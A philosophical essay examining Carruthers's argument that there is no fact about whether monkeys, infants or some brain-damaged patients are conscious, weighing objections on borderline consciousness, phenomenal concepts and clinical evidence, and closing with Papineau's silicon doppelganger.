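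In animals, Birch would also test whether masking disrupts the abilities linked to consciousness. Suppose a bee can learn several difficult things from a brief flash. If a mask shown right after the flash removed all those abilities together but left simpler reactions to it, that would suggest a mechanism like the one masking affects in humans. The case for a shared core would be weaker if the mask removed some abilities and spared others in no clear pattern. One ability on its own is weak evidence. Birch points out that a worm with only 302 neurons can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus, and so can rats' spinal cords when disconnected from the brain.

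Showing that the core is enough for consciousness would be harder. Birch calls the difficulty the dilemma of demandingness. There is good evidence that the full human network is enough, because people who have it can report their experiences. But no other animal has all of it. If researchers require less of the network, more animals qualify, but the human evidence gets weaker, because people who have only the reduced version usually can't report anything.

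Merker's theory shows how difficult such evidence is to interpret. He relied on children born with severe damage to the cortex, whose carers said they recognised their siblings and responded to them with emotion. Critics replied that the children had some cortex left, which might explain the behaviour. It is also uncertain whether such behaviour shows consciousness.

Even clear evidence of a shared broadcasting mechanism would not by itself persuade Carruthers. In the discussion of *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he says that scientists should study broadcasting in other species, but that once they drop the question about consciousness, they have no special reason to study it over, for example, the networks that guide movement. He could accept that Birch's core had been found and still say that calling it "consciousness" was a stipulation. Birch therefore also needs a claim about reference,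 such as Simon's, which in turn depends on a mechanism like Birch's existing.

### Black's route through introspection

Black thinks people already know something about which functions matter, because they can learn it by examining their own experience. He agrees with Carruthers that no description of a creature's functions entails that it is conscious. But he thinks that a creature's being conscious does entail that its mind is organised in a certain way. Phenomenal concepts would then be only partly isolated.

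If a woman looks at an apple and tries to attend to her experience instead of the apple, she finds herself attending to the apple's colour and shape. Black infers from this that most experiences are essentially about something. He adds that on nearly all theories of representation, a state can be about something only if its content is available to systems that pursue goals.

Her experience is also unified. The red, the shape and the smell all belong to one apple, which she sees in relation to her own body, and what she sees now follows from what she saw a moment ago. Feelings such as hunger and pain move her to act. Black concludes that conscious experience must provide a unified, constantly updated map of the creature in its environment and make that map available to the systems that make decisions. If so, decision-making matters more than speech, and we have a reason to prefer some weightings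 of the workspace's features over others.

One might object that a creature could feel pain without being disposed to do anything about it. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", who have trained themselves never to show pain. Black answers that they still feel an urge to react, which is why they need the training. Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" can't move, but they have feelings about the weather. Black says these feelings still affect their later mental states, and would dispose them to act if they became able to.

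The link between experience and decision-making is less secure than Black suggests. The woman may discover by introspection that her experience is about an apple, but the claim that only a state with consumer systems can be about anything comes from philosophical theories of representation, not from introspection. Black also grants that a single shade of red, considered on its own, may not seem to have functional structure. Carruthers can reply that a concept such as "*this* red" is isolated in the way he claims, even if experience as a whole has the structure Black describes.

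Black also says that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a creature that has such a map might still not be conscious. Barron and Klein argue that the superior colliculus, in the vertebrate midbrain, models the moving animal in its environment much as the insect's central complex does. Yet Birch notes that people with blindsight have an intact midbrain. If these people are right that they see nothing in part of their visual field, a map of this kind is not enough for conscious vision. Black therefore gives a reason to care less about whether a monkey can talk, but he does not show how much of the workspace a monkey needs to be conscious.

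### Michel's doubts

Michel does not accept Carruthers's conclusion about animals but, like Carruthers, he thinks it is unclear which features of the workspace are essential to consciousness. Black's map is only a partial answer, because it leaves out whatever distinguishes conscious from unconscious perception in people with blindsight.

Like Birch, Michel asks how anyone could test a proposed core in animals without already knowing which of them are conscious. Bayne and Shea's method avoids some of this circularity, because researchers can look for a common cause in humans first and then in animals, without starting from a list of conscious animals. But they still face the dilemma of demandingness when they work out which parts of the human mechanism are essential.

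The shared core can't be defined too simply, either. Michel points out that the human brain contains many small-scale broadcasts, including some in the dorsal visual stream, which Carruthers regards as unconscious. A definition loose enough to include whatever broadcasting a bee has might include these too. A defender of the core would have to explain how the bee's broadcasting differs from them. Citing the bee's behaviour would not be enough, since the dorsal stream also guides behaviour.

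Michel's remaining doubt is whether core mechanisms such as attention and working memory are ever simply present or absent. Carruthers similarly says in his slides that all the systems involved vary in internal complexity. Such variation doesn't rule out a natural kind, because mechanisms of different complexity can work on the same principle, just as a rowing boat and an ocean liner float for the same reason. But the principle might operate only partly in some animals.

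Bayne and Shea accept that even if consciousness is a natural kind, some creatures may be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. They find this mildly counterintuitive but not unusual in biology, where properties that people think of as all-or-nothing, such as life, can have borderline cases. On their view, monkeys could be definitely conscious while some simpler animals are borderline cases. Carruthers could not describe those animals as partly conscious, because he holds that there is no such thing as partial consciousness.

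## Is consciousness really all-or-nothing?

Carruthers denies that there is partial consciousness because he can't make sense of any example. Even a patient who hears only a mumble of voices as an anaesthetic takes hold definitely hears something.

Step 2 of the argument about animals depends on the claim that consciousness is all-or-nothing. If a monkey could be partly conscious, having a mind that partly resembles the human global workspace might make it so, and there would be no mismatch between the concept of consciousness and the theory.

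### What a borderline case would be

Baldness has borderline cases, unlike being a triangle. For some men, it isn't quite right to say that they are bald or that they aren't, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter.

In a borderline case of consciousness, it would be neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is something it is like to be in a state. Schwitzgebel (2023) defends such cases in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, but distinguishes them from experiences with indefinite content. A person can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, or have a name on the tip of her tongue and know only its first letter and rough length. In both cases, she is definitely having an experience.

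The kind of experience can be unclear too. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2016) allows that a sensation may be on the border between a pain and a tickle, but points out that there must then be a sensation to classify. A very faint experience is not a borderline case of consciousness either, since it is completely true that the person is having it.

These distinctions deal with the most familiar supposed examples of partial consciousness. They don't rule out others, because Carruthers's examples are all experiences that people can remember or describe, and those were likely to be definite cases of consciousness.

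### The case for borderline consciousness

Schwitzgebel argues by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp line separates what is conscious from what isn't, or there are borderline cases. He finds the first two views highly counterintuitive, and he thinks most people who hold them still have to choose between the other two. For example, a panpsychist who believes that every electron is conscious must also say which combinations of particles are.

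Schwitzgebel thinks a sharp line is unlikely because most naturalistic theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. On the workspace theory, one can ask how widely information has to spread, to which systems and for how long. Even snails and jellyfish use neural signals to coordinate whole-body movements. He cites Carruthers's own book as saying that workspaces vary by degrees outside humans.

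Carruthers can answer that ignition provides a sharp line in humans. Schwitzgebel compares this idea to water freezing, a sudden change produced by a gradual fall in temperature. But freezing takes time, and so does any change in the brain. If there could never be even a millisecond of borderline consciousness, consciousness would have to be sharper than the brain process it depends on. A reader of *The Negative Semantic Argument* similarly objected that a light switch only seems to work instantly.

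Schwitzgebel also points to experiments in which people's responses and brain activity fell between the usual patterns for conscious and unconscious perception. Falling asleep and going under an anaesthetic are even less clear-cut, because different abilities and brain networks change at different times. People sometimes report dreams from outside REM sleep, the stage associated with long, story-like dreams, and some patients are apparently conscious under general anaesthesia. Consciousness might still switch on or off at one exact moment during these changes, but if memory, attention and action hardly changed at that moment, the switch would make almost no difference to anything else.

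This evidence is compatible with the masking experiments that impress Carruthers, which test whether an awake person sees a particular stimulus. Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be typical but denies that all transitions are sudden.

Perhaps the sharp line marks the appearance of a very small amount of consciousness, as owning one penny differs from owning nothing. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View and asks which animal would have only a penny's worth. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. Ants and snails also sense too much to be good candidates. This reasoning pushes the line towards something as simple as a thermostat, and the view that such simple things are conscious is close to panpsychism.

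Schwitzgebel agrees with Carruthers that nobody can imagine what a borderline conscious state is like. But he thinks the request to imagine one is paradoxical, because any state a person imagines in this way will be definitely conscious. Similarly, someone who looked through a filter that showed only definitely bald men would never see a borderline case of baldness. He also compares the request to a pupil's complaint that imaginary numbers make no sense because nobody can picture 3*i* sheep.

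This reply badly weakens Carruthers's appeal to what people can imagine. People would fail to imagine a borderline state whether or not such states existed, so their failure is poor evidence that there are none. Carruthers reasons similarly about qualia when he says people would be tempted to believe in them even if there were none.

### Does graded content make consciousness graded?

Barcellos tries to show that Carruthers's theory contradicts itself. If consciousness is just broadcast representational content, and such content comes in degrees, then consciousness must come in degrees too.

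One of Barcellos's examples comes from the philosopher Michael Tye. The word "meat" may have meant anything edible before it came to mean flesh. The new meaning probably spread gradually, perhaps reaching London before Carlisle, so at some point it was unclear which meaning people in Carlisle had in mind. Barcellos considers the objection that each person might have switched abruptly, but he thinks it more likely that a man who had always used the old meaning would keep using it for a while and need a friend from London to correct him.

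Because Carruthers is concerned with nonconceptual content, Barcellos adds a drawing that people can see as either a rat or a man's face. He says the change from one to the other is gradual, and that infants and animals without concepts are subject to such ambiguity too.

Both examples show at most that it can be unclear *which* content a state has. As with the speckled hen, someone whose perception is changing from rat to man may not definitely be seeing either, but she is still definitely having a visual experience.

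Barcellos's argument from evolution is better. Wings developed gradually from limbs that did other things, so some ancestral limbs were neither definitely wings nor definitely something else. Carruthers accepts a theory on which representation depends on biological function. If representations also evolved gradually, some early creatures had states that were neither definitely representations nor definitely not. It would be unclear whether those creatures had any content *at all*, and so whether they had any broadcast content.

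But this doesn't make consciousness graded in adult humans. It may be unclear whether a café with a drinks licence is a restaurant, and therefore whether it is a licensed restaurant, but anything that is clearly a restaurant either has a licence or doesn't. Similarly, adult human perceptions clearly have content, so whether they are conscious can depend only on whether they are broadcast. Carruthers can say that there is also no fact of the matter about whether the early creatures were conscious.

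Carruthers doesn't have to claim that representations come in degrees everywhere except in consciousness, which Barcellos would call ad hoc. He can treat adult human perceptions, conscious or not, as clear cases of representation, just as an eagle's wing is a clear case of a wing. The argument therefore doesn't show a contradiction, but it does show that the property Carruthers identifies with consciousness can't have sharp boundaries in every creature. He can accept this, since he suggested in his slides that the concept may be all-or-nothing even if the property isn't.

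### Why the concept might have no borderline cases

Philosophers have tried to explain, without relying on what people can imagine, why the concept of consciousness would be all-or-nothing. Michael Antony argued in a 2008 paper that a vague concept needs a dimension along which things vary, and that a thing's position on it explains whether the thing is a clear case, a borderline case or neither. For baldness, the dimension might be the number of hairs. According to Simon, Antony thinks the concept of consciousness contains no information about anything material, and so has no such dimension.

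Simon agrees with Antony's conclusion but not with his argument. He notes that Berit Brogaard thinks the requirement is so strict that even "bald" would fail it. Antony's argument also depends on a speculative claim about what information the mind stores with a concept. Someone might find zombies conceivable and still think that functional complexity is part of the concept of a conscious being, in which case complexity could be the missing dimension.

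In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon starts instead from how competent speakers recognise borderline cases. In a roomful of European men of ordinary size, a man who is 5 feet 10 inches is a borderline case of "tall", and his height explains why. Simon argues that every borderline case has a description that shows a sufficiently competent speaker why it is borderline, not just that it is. He calls this the Positive Characterization Thesis.

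He then applies the thesis to consciousness:

1. If a creature is a borderline case of being conscious, some description of it shows why.
2. Zombies are conceivable, so a physical or functional description never rules out that the creature is definitely a zombie.
3. A description that showed the creature to be borderline would rule this out, since a borderline case is not definitely a zombie.
4. So no physical or functional description shows a creature to be borderline.
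5. Descriptions that mention experience do no better, because they either just say that the case is borderline or rely on another term that raises the same problem.
6. So there are no borderline cases of being conscious.

One of Carruthers's examples is a message in a creature's mind that is about to reach enough systems to count as globally broadcast. A person could know exactly how far the message had spread, and her concept of consciousness would still give her no reason to call the creature a borderline case.

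Carruthers accepts that zombies are conceivable, so he could use this argument. It would give him a better reason to call the concept all-or-nothing than his failure to imagine a counterexample. But the argument is awkward for a physicalist. Simon credits Antony with observing that the leading analyses of consciousness use vague terms, so if the concept isn't vague, they can be at most approximately correct. Availability to "many systems" is also vague.

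Schwitzgebel thinks a correct theory could identify borderline cases. Suppose a workspace of a certain size were definitely enough for consciousness and a much smaller one definitely weren't. Researchers could then study the sizes in between. Simon would answer that a zombie would still be conceivable despite their measurements. Carruthers, however, thinks that what we can conceive of depends on our concepts and doesn't reveal what consciousness is. He can therefore use Simon's argument to defend a claim about the concept, but not to show that the property itself is sharp.

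Tye's work shows how much a philosopher can have to accept in order to treat consciousness as a sharp property. In *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), a blog post, Schwitzgebel recalls that Tye had earlier defended, though not in detail, the view that consciousness is vague. A review of Tye's 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* describes the intuition against that view, which is that a dim light is still definitely a light. Barcellos reports that Tye now regards all physical phenomena as gradual except intrinsic properties in a hypothetical reality below the quantum level, and groups him with the panpsychists. Carruthers could hardly accept this position, since he denies that experience has an intrinsic nature.

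### Vagueness and other kinds of indeterminacy

In the discussion of *The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers attributes the trouble with phenomenal concepts to indeterminacy rather than to ambiguity or vagueness. Simon's distinction between vagueness and other kinds of indeterminacy explains how a concept could fail to be vague even though nothing settles whether it applies.

If Kripke's puzzle about "plus" has no solution, the word is indeterminate, but Simon thinks it isn't vague. In Kripke's own version, the rival operation differs from addition even for fairly small numbers that a person happens never to have added, so nothing would settle whether 67 plus 58 is 125. Competent speakers can be sensitive to the vagueness of "bald" because they meet men they hesitate to call bald, but nothing about 67 plus 58 makes them hesitate in that way. In his review of Carruthers's book, Simon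 calls vagueness semantic and other indeterminacies "meta-semantic", which means they concern what gives a word its meaning.

The concept "this" could be indeterminate in the same way. A woman who applies it to her own experiences may never meet one that seems to be only half an experience. But her use of the concept may fit several properties equally well, only some of which a monkey has. There would then be no fact about whether the monkey is conscious, even though the concept isn't vague. The concept wouldn't be ambiguous in the ordinary way either. If someone says she is going to the bank, we can ask whether she means a riverbank or a building. Asking the woman what she means by "this" wouldn't help, because she has no further intention to report.

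*Borderline consciousness* (2023), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, reports that Schwitzgebel draws a similar contrast when he discusses Papineau. On Papineau's view, nothing settles whether "consciousness" means recurrent processing in the brain, a global workspace or higher-order thought. Schwitzgebel calls this "kind indeterminacy". A snail could definitely have recurrent processing and definitely lack higher-order thought, and there might still be no fact about whether it was conscious. Schwitzgebel's own borderline snail is instead a borderline case of consciousness in the way that a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of baldness.

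Carruthers thinks that animals resemble humans by degrees, as men differ in how much hair they have, but that the concept of consciousness doesn't determine which similarities matter. Someone who thinks consciousness has borderline cases can therefore agree with him that a monkey is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. They would still disagree about whether the monkey is in an intermediate state of consciousness.

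### The charge of a double standard

Birch accuses Carruthers of a double standard for protecting the intuition that consciousness has no degrees while expecting people to give up the intuition that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. Birch thinks scientific progress may lead people to reconsider whether consciousness has degrees, but he doubts it will persuade them that there are no facts about consciousness to discover beyond healthy adult humans.

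If Michel had to give up one of the two intuitions, he would also give up the first and accept that consciousness comes in degrees. People disagree about which animals are conscious, but he thinks they probably agree that there is a fact about whether an animal is conscious.

Carruthers can't answer just by saying that partial consciousness is hard to imagine, because it is also hard to imagine that there is no fact about whether a monkey is conscious. Both difficulties seem to come from picturing consciousness as an inner light that must be either on or off. If giving up qualia means giving up that picture, we should no longer use it to support either intuition.

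Carruthers could give a better reply by combining his account of phenomenal concepts with Simon's argument. The concept "this" is isolated from all physical and functional descriptions, so it gives a person no standard for recognising a creature as a borderline case. That is why partial consciousness makes no sense to her. For the same reason, the concept does not determine how much an animal must resemble a human to count as conscious. Carruthers therefore has a reason to treat the two intuitions differently, because the concept's isolation supports the intuition that consciousness does not come in degrees but undermines the intuition that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious.

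Carruthers could add that the two intuitions rest on different evidence. Each person can look for half-experiences in her own mind, where she applies the concept of consciousness directly, but nobody has applied it directly to a monkey's states. This point is weaker, because Schwitzgebel has explained why such a search would find nothing even if there were borderline states.

The reconstructed reply resolves the charge that Carruthers is inconsistent, but it applies only to the concept of consciousness that people now have. Suppose researchers found that the abilities linked to human consciousness fade together, at the same rate, from one species to the next. People might start to call some animals less conscious than others and find that intelligible. Carruthers would say they had adopted a new concept by stipulation. Birch could fairly reply that they had learned something about consciousness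 and improved the concept they already had.

Michel's choice alone would not restore a fact about the monkey, though, because how conscious it was would still depend on how one weighed its resemblances to humans, unless something such as Birch's shared core mechanism settled the weights. The positive semantic argument also doesn't assume that consciousness is all-or-nothing. And Birch himself argues in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (2022) that materialists like Carruthers can hardly avoid some radical indeterminacy, which makes it less strange for Carruthers to doubt that there is always a fact.

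### Simon's repair

Simon finds a tension in Carruthers's book. Carruthers says that any mental state, "in humans, at any rate", is either conscious or definitely unconscious, but he later accepts that there may be no fact of the matter about some humans, such as infants. If their consciousness is not all-or-nothing, his claim about humans is false. If it can still count as all-or-nothing when nothing settles whether they have it, his opponents can say the same about the unclear cases in their own theories.

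Carruthers uses the all-or-nothing condition to reject integrated information theory, Merker's theory and Block's theory. But if "all-or-nothing" means only "not vague", all three can meet the condition. For instance, a supporter of integrated information theory could say that the concept of consciousness isn't vague, and that the cases where her theory gives no clear answer involve another kind of indeterminacy. Ignition would then no longer give the workspace theory an advantage on this condition.

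Simon suggests the narrower condition that if a being is definitely conscious, each of its states with content is either definitely conscious or definitely not. Infants and animals are no longer counterexamples if they are not definitely conscious beings. Ignition becomes relevant again because it can separate an adult's conscious perceptions from unconscious ones, at least if we ignore the brief period during ignition. Theories without such a threshold may be unable to do this.

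Simon isn't sure that Carruthers can defend even the narrower condition, which rules out every form of indeterminacy, not just vagueness. Introspection gives the condition limited support. The patient who hears a mumble of voices can tell that she is hearing something. But if she notices the hum of a machine only when it stops, she may not be able to tell whether she consciously heard it before then.

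Ignition might not settle such cases either. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel suggests that there could be "half-ignitions", in which information only partly reaches a workspace and is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. Experiments might show that these never happen in adult humans. But if Carruthers needed those experiments to establish the condition, he could no longer present it as something people know about consciousness before they choose a theory.

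The repair also doesn't support step 2 where the argument most needs it. The narrower condition applies only to definitely conscious beings, and a monkey may not be one, so someone could still say that a monkey is partly conscious. To rule out that answer, Carruthers has to rely on the isolation of phenomenal concepts, as before.

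## Does the argument also remove the facts about human consciousness?

Carruthers extends his conclusion to some humans. In the discussion of *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he says there is no fact of the matter about consciousness in infants, young children and some adults with brain damage. As with monkeys, his reason is that the workspace theory applies to these people only by degrees, whereas consciousness doesn't come in degrees. Simon finds the same concession in the last chapter of the book, where it covers infants and people with severe cognitive impairments.

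Carruthers used to hold that newborns are not conscious (Passos-Ferreira 2023, *Are Infants Conscious?*, citing his 2000 book). He now thinks that denying they are conscious is as unfounded as asserting it. His positive semantic argument leads to the same result, because a newborn can't think about its own perceptions, and imagining it with an adult's dispositions to judge would mean imagining a different mind.

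Infants are a harder case than monkeys in one respect, because every adult was once an infant. As Passos-Ferreira points out, people can't remember their first months, so they have to study infant experience from the outside. Carruthers thinks there is no fact about whether there was anything it was like to be a particular woman when she was two weeks old, though most people would expect there to be one, even if nobody can now find it out. Since there is a fact about her now, it must have arisen as she grew up. Carruthers gives no age for this, and speaks only of a "normal fairly mature human". The abilities he has in mind develop gradually, so for some children it will be unclear even whether there is a fact.

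Passos-Ferreira argues that babies are conscious from birth. She identifies behaviour and brain activity that go with consciousness in adults, who can report their experiences, and then looks for the same signs in babies. Her main example is pain. If an injury produces a response in a baby's brain much like an adult's, and not just a spinal reflex, she takes conscious pain to be the best explanation. Carruthers could accept all her observations and reject only the inference to consciousness, because these signs can be evidence that babies are conscious only if there is a fact about whether they are.

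### From infants to everyone else

Black thinks that the argument proves too much and that, among humans, Carruthers can't limit it to infants. He begins with young children and people with cognitive disabilities, who lack some of the abilities Carruthers uses to define the workspace. Black thinks it is clear that some of them are conscious in the same way and to the same extent as healthy adults. He also expects a good theory to specify when human beings become conscious and when they stop being conscious. He admits that none of this is likely to persuade Carruthers, who can accept that there is no fact of the matter in these cases.

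Black therefore considers healthy adults, who differ in how they think, perceive and move, both individually and across cultures. These differences presumably reflect differences in their cognitive systems, so one person's workspace may serve somewhat different abilities from another's. Black argues that if there is no correct way to weigh the differences between a person and a monkey, there is also none for the differences between two people.

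In the last stage of the argument, a woman knows that she is conscious, and she may know that her own cognitive architecture explains it. But everyone else's architecture differs from hers at least a little, so she would have to conclude that there is no fact about whether anyone else is conscious. A reader of *The Positive Semantic Argument* similarly argued that no two people's brains go through exactly the same events, so someone would have to stipulate how much similarity is enough among humans too. Carruthers replied to the reader's comment but not to this point.

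Carruthers has a good answer to the last stage. He already allows that a creature is conscious if it resembles the human case closely enough on any reasonable way of weighing the similarities. Two healthy adults may differ in how many digits they can keep in mind, but both have the full set of consumer systems, so only a standard that demanded a near-perfect match would exclude one of them. That standard would also exclude the woman when she is exhausted or ten years older. She applies the concept "this" to her own experience at those times too, so her use of it already covers differences about as large as those between two healthy adults.

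Carruthers's truth condition gives the same answer without any weighing. Other mature adults can already think about their own perceptual states, so we can apply the condition to them without supposing any great change to their minds.

Some perceptual differences need separate treatment because they affect which experiences a person has but leave it clear that he has some. Barcellos makes an exception for colour-blind people when he applies the condition to an experience of colour. A man who can't tell red from green may have no state like the woman's experience of red, but he can still judge that some of his states are this-E, Carruthers's label for experience in general. Many of the differences Black mentions seem to be of this kind.

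### People who have lost language or introspection

This answer works for anyone who can think about their own perceptions, but some adults may be unable to. A reader of *The Negative Semantic Argument* asked about people with damage to Wernicke's area, who can't understand language or communicate with it, and people with prefrontal damage who can't introspect. He also mentioned akinetic mutism, in which a patient is awake but hardly moves or speaks. The reader said we tend to regard such people as conscious if they show any ability to perceive their surroundings. Carruthers rejected this appeal to intuition and then made his concession about brain damage. He didn't say which patients he meant, and his view has different consequences for different conditions.

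A person who loses language may still meet the truth condition, which requires only a judgement that some of one's states are like *this*, because that judgement may not need words. A woman with aphasia meets it if she can attend to her headache and wonder at how strange it is that anything should feel like that. She may have lost that ability along with her language if such reflection depends on inner speech, which psychologists would have to find out. Similarly, a patient with akinetic mutism might still have the required thoughts but be unable to act on them, or might have few thoughts at all.

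The loss of introspection is a more difficult case for Carruthers. If a drug removed a man's ability to think about his own mind for one hour and affected nothing else, he would still chat about football, notice that the kettle is boiling and plan his supper. To apply the condition to him, we have to suppose that he has dispositions he lacks during that hour.

If that supposition is illegitimate, there is no fact about whether the man is conscious during the hour, although there is one before and after it. Whether there is a fact about him would then depend on a single consumer system, yet the negative semantic argument was that nothing in the concept makes one system matter more than the others. If the supposition is legitimate because it changes so little, the man is conscious. But then a creature can be conscious without being able to think about its own perceptions, and Carruthers has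 to say how much we can change a mind before the condition fails. He could still say that a monkey's mind would need far too much changing, but that would be a judgement about degrees of resemblance, which the condition seemed to make unnecessary.

The man's own testimony wouldn't settle the matter. When the drug wears off, he may remember the kettle and insist that there was something it was like to hear it. Carruthers can reply that the man is now applying his concept to a memory, with all his consumer systems working again.

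### Which people are unconscious?

Black expects Carruthers to appeal to testimony more generally. People can tell researchers what they experience, and researchers can then work out which capacities those people share. Black objects that testimony identifies only people who are conscious. To find out which capacities matter, researchers also need to know which people are not conscious, and if there is no fact about whether some people are conscious, it is unclear what the theory has to explain. He says a theory might reasonably cover only humans, but it could not reasonably cover only some of them.

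He adds that Dehaene regards the diagnosis of unresponsive patients as a critical test for any theory of consciousness. At the bedside, a patient in a vegetative state, who has periods of wakefulness but shows no awareness, can look like a patient with total locked-in syndrome, who is fully aware but completely paralysed.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), which Dehaene co-wrote, shows how hard the diagnosis is. The study included 353 adults with severe brain injuries or illnesses at six centres. Staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within seven days before or after that examination, researchers also recorded the patient's brain activity with functional MRI, EEG or both while asking the patient, for example, to imagine playing tennis or to open and close a hand.

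At the bedside, 241 of the patients neither followed commands nor spoke intelligibly, but brain recordings indicated that 60 of them (25%) were following commands. Slightly under half of these 60 had been diagnosed with coma or vegetative state, and the rest had shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

The other 112 patients did respond to commands or speak at the bedside, but only 43 of them (38%) responded in the recordings. The test therefore misses most of the people who ought to pass it, so failing it is poor evidence that a patient is unconscious. The 25% is also not a reliable estimate for unresponsive patients in general, because the rate ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients in different ways.

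In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026) describes a patient in an earlier study who failed a test of this kind, later recovered, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it. Hawkins, a specialist in palliative care for neurological patients, argues that clinicians should presume such patients are conscious whatever the recordings show.

Carruthers can accept that there are hidden facts about many of these patients. The 60 who passed had to understand an instruction, remember it and keep their attention on it for minutes. The recordings don't show directly that they could think about their own experience, but an adult who can do all this can probably do that too. So Carruthers can say that these patients and the woman who recovered were conscious, and that the bedside examination missed it.

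Carruthers's view is harder to accept when applied to patients who have lost much of the workspace. Families often ask Hawkins whether a patient can hear them. On Carruthers's view, doctors may be able to find out whether the patient's brain distinguishes speech from noise, or even whether she understands some of what is said, but there may be no further fact about whether it is like anything for her to hear a familiar voice. The diagnosis would still be useful, because doctors define these conditions by wakefulness and awareness of the surroundings, which Carruthers agrees come in degrees, and the workspace theory could still help them estimate how much a patient's brain can do. Black would presumably answer that Dehaene wanted the theory to detect experience itself.

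Black's point about contrast is weaker. The main experiments supporting the workspace theory compare trials in which a person sees a stimulus, such as a masked digit, with trials in which the same person misses it, rather than comparing conscious people with unconscious ones. The theory therefore needs examples of unconscious states, which healthy adults can supply. Carruthers can keep this evidence while leaving open whether infants and some patients are conscious, provided that some states in healthy adults are definitely unconscious.

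### Michel's dilemma

Michel doubts that Carruthers is entitled to say even that. Besides the global workspace, the human brain has many small-scale broadcasts, for instance in the upper midbrain and in the dorsal visual stream, which guides movement. When a man reaches for a cup, his dorsal stream adjusts his grip to the cup's width without his having to think about it. Carruthers calls this stream "deeply inaccessible to consciousness". A bee's broadcasts may be on a similar scale, but Carruthers says there is no fact about whether the bee is conscious. Michel asks whether there is a fact about whether the small broadcasts in the man's brain are conscious.

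Suppose there is a fact about whether these states are conscious, and that they are unconscious. There must be a reason, perhaps that they reach too few systems or that they don't reach the systems used for reflection. Either reason seems to apply to the bee too, so the answer for the bee should also be a definite no. The second reason would also apply to any monkey that can't reflect on its own perceptions.

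The workspace theory, as Birch describes it, holds that localised processing outside the workspace is unconscious. The trials on which people miss the digit are supposed to be examples. But if there is no fact about whether the local activity on those trials was conscious, researchers have compared conscious perception with something that has no definite status. The comparison then no longer shows that broadcasting makes the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

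Carruthers would lose the masking experiments. He would also lose support for rejecting rival theories and for refusing to count all nonconceptual content as conscious, because he relies on definite cases of unconscious perception for both.

Carruthers could accept the first alternative more easily. He could say that bees are definitely not conscious and keep his conclusion for monkeys and crows, although he would have to withdraw the honeybee as an example, since his slides list it beside the chicken and the salmon. He may not need to rule out consciousness in bees, because the honeybees that learned to match colours in a maze must have used more than the kind of signal that adjusts a person's grip. But he would then have to explain why this difference is enough to move the bee from "definitely not conscious" to "no fact of the matter", and he has no scale for measuring it.

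### States that a person cannot think about

A better reply starts from how people use the concept "this". A woman in a masking experiment applies it to her experience of the digit she saw but not to the digit she missed, even when the researcher tells her it was on the screen. She already has the dispositions that govern the concept, so we can see what they exclude without changing anything about her mind. A bee has no such dispositions, so nothing in its mind settles whether the concept applies to its states. The same kind of small broadcast could then be definitely unconscious in the woman and have no definite status in the bee.

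Carruthers's wording fits this reply. When he recommends studying the networks that guide movement in animals, he calls their outputs "unconscious in ourselves" and doesn't say they are unconscious in the animals. Simon's proposed repair, which applies only to beings that are definitely conscious, allows the same difference between humans and bees.

However, being unable to think about a state is different from judging that it isn't like this. Someone looking for a home may never have crossed the river, but the streets on the other side may still be the sort of place where she should live. In his own comparison, Carruthers asks what she would judge if she went there. The matching question about the dorsal stream is what a person would judge if its signal entered her workspace, and she would probably judge that it was like this. Carruthers can object that the signal would then no longer be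 the one we asked about. But when he makes that objection about monkeys, he concludes that there is no fact of the matter. To conclude instead that the dorsal signal is unconscious, he has to count lack of access against a state in a human but not in a monkey.

The woman's use of the concept only partly justifies this. She does not apply it to the missed digit because no information about the digit reached the systems she uses to think and speak. She would do the same whether or not the local activity was itself conscious. Michel makes a related point when he says that the main workspace just happens to be the one connected to our system for thinking about minds.

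Suppose surgeons put a living bee's brain inside the woman's skull and connected it to nothing. She couldn't think about its states, but that wouldn't make them definitely unconscious. Her concept can therefore exclude only states of her own mind, and it shows only that those states are not among *her* experiences. Someone could still ask whether her dorsal stream has experiences of its own, and Carruthers would have to answer, as he does for the bee, that there is no fact of the matter.

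Carruthers can accept this. The workspace theory would then explain which states are conscious for the person who reports them, and the missed digit would still serve as an unconscious baseline. This reply greatly weakens Michel's second alternative, but it also weakens Carruthers's case against Block, who thinks that people are conscious of more in a crowded display than they can report. If "unconscious" means only that the person can't reflect on a state, then the items that people can't reflect on are unconscious by definition, and experimental results can't count against Block.

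## Does the argument apply to machines?

Carruthers seems not to have applied his argument to machines. In the discussion of *The Positive Semantic Argument*, when a reader asked whether his book covered mental content, cognition or artificial systems, he discussed content and cognitive architecture but not machines. It is natural to extend the argument to them, though. Black points out that it applies to many theories that explain consciousness by cognitive functions, and a machine could have some of those functions and lack others.

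Two older arguments about artificial minds reach conclusions that are easy to confuse with Carruthers's.

### Papineau's doppelganger

In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau imagines a "silicon doppelganger", a being organised like a human down to some detailed level but with silicon-based chemistry. Suppose researchers find a physical property, P, that people's brains have whenever they report pain and never when they deny it. Any brain with P also has a more abstract property, S, which is a pattern of causes and effects, so S matches people's reports equally well. If someone pricks the doppelganger with a pin, it will have S without P. It is in pain if pain is S, but not if pain is P.

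Asking the doppelganger won't help, because a being organised like us will say "I am in pain" whether or not it is. Papineau thinks the same would be true of a person if surgeons replaced their damaged pain mechanisms with silicon ones that worked the same way.

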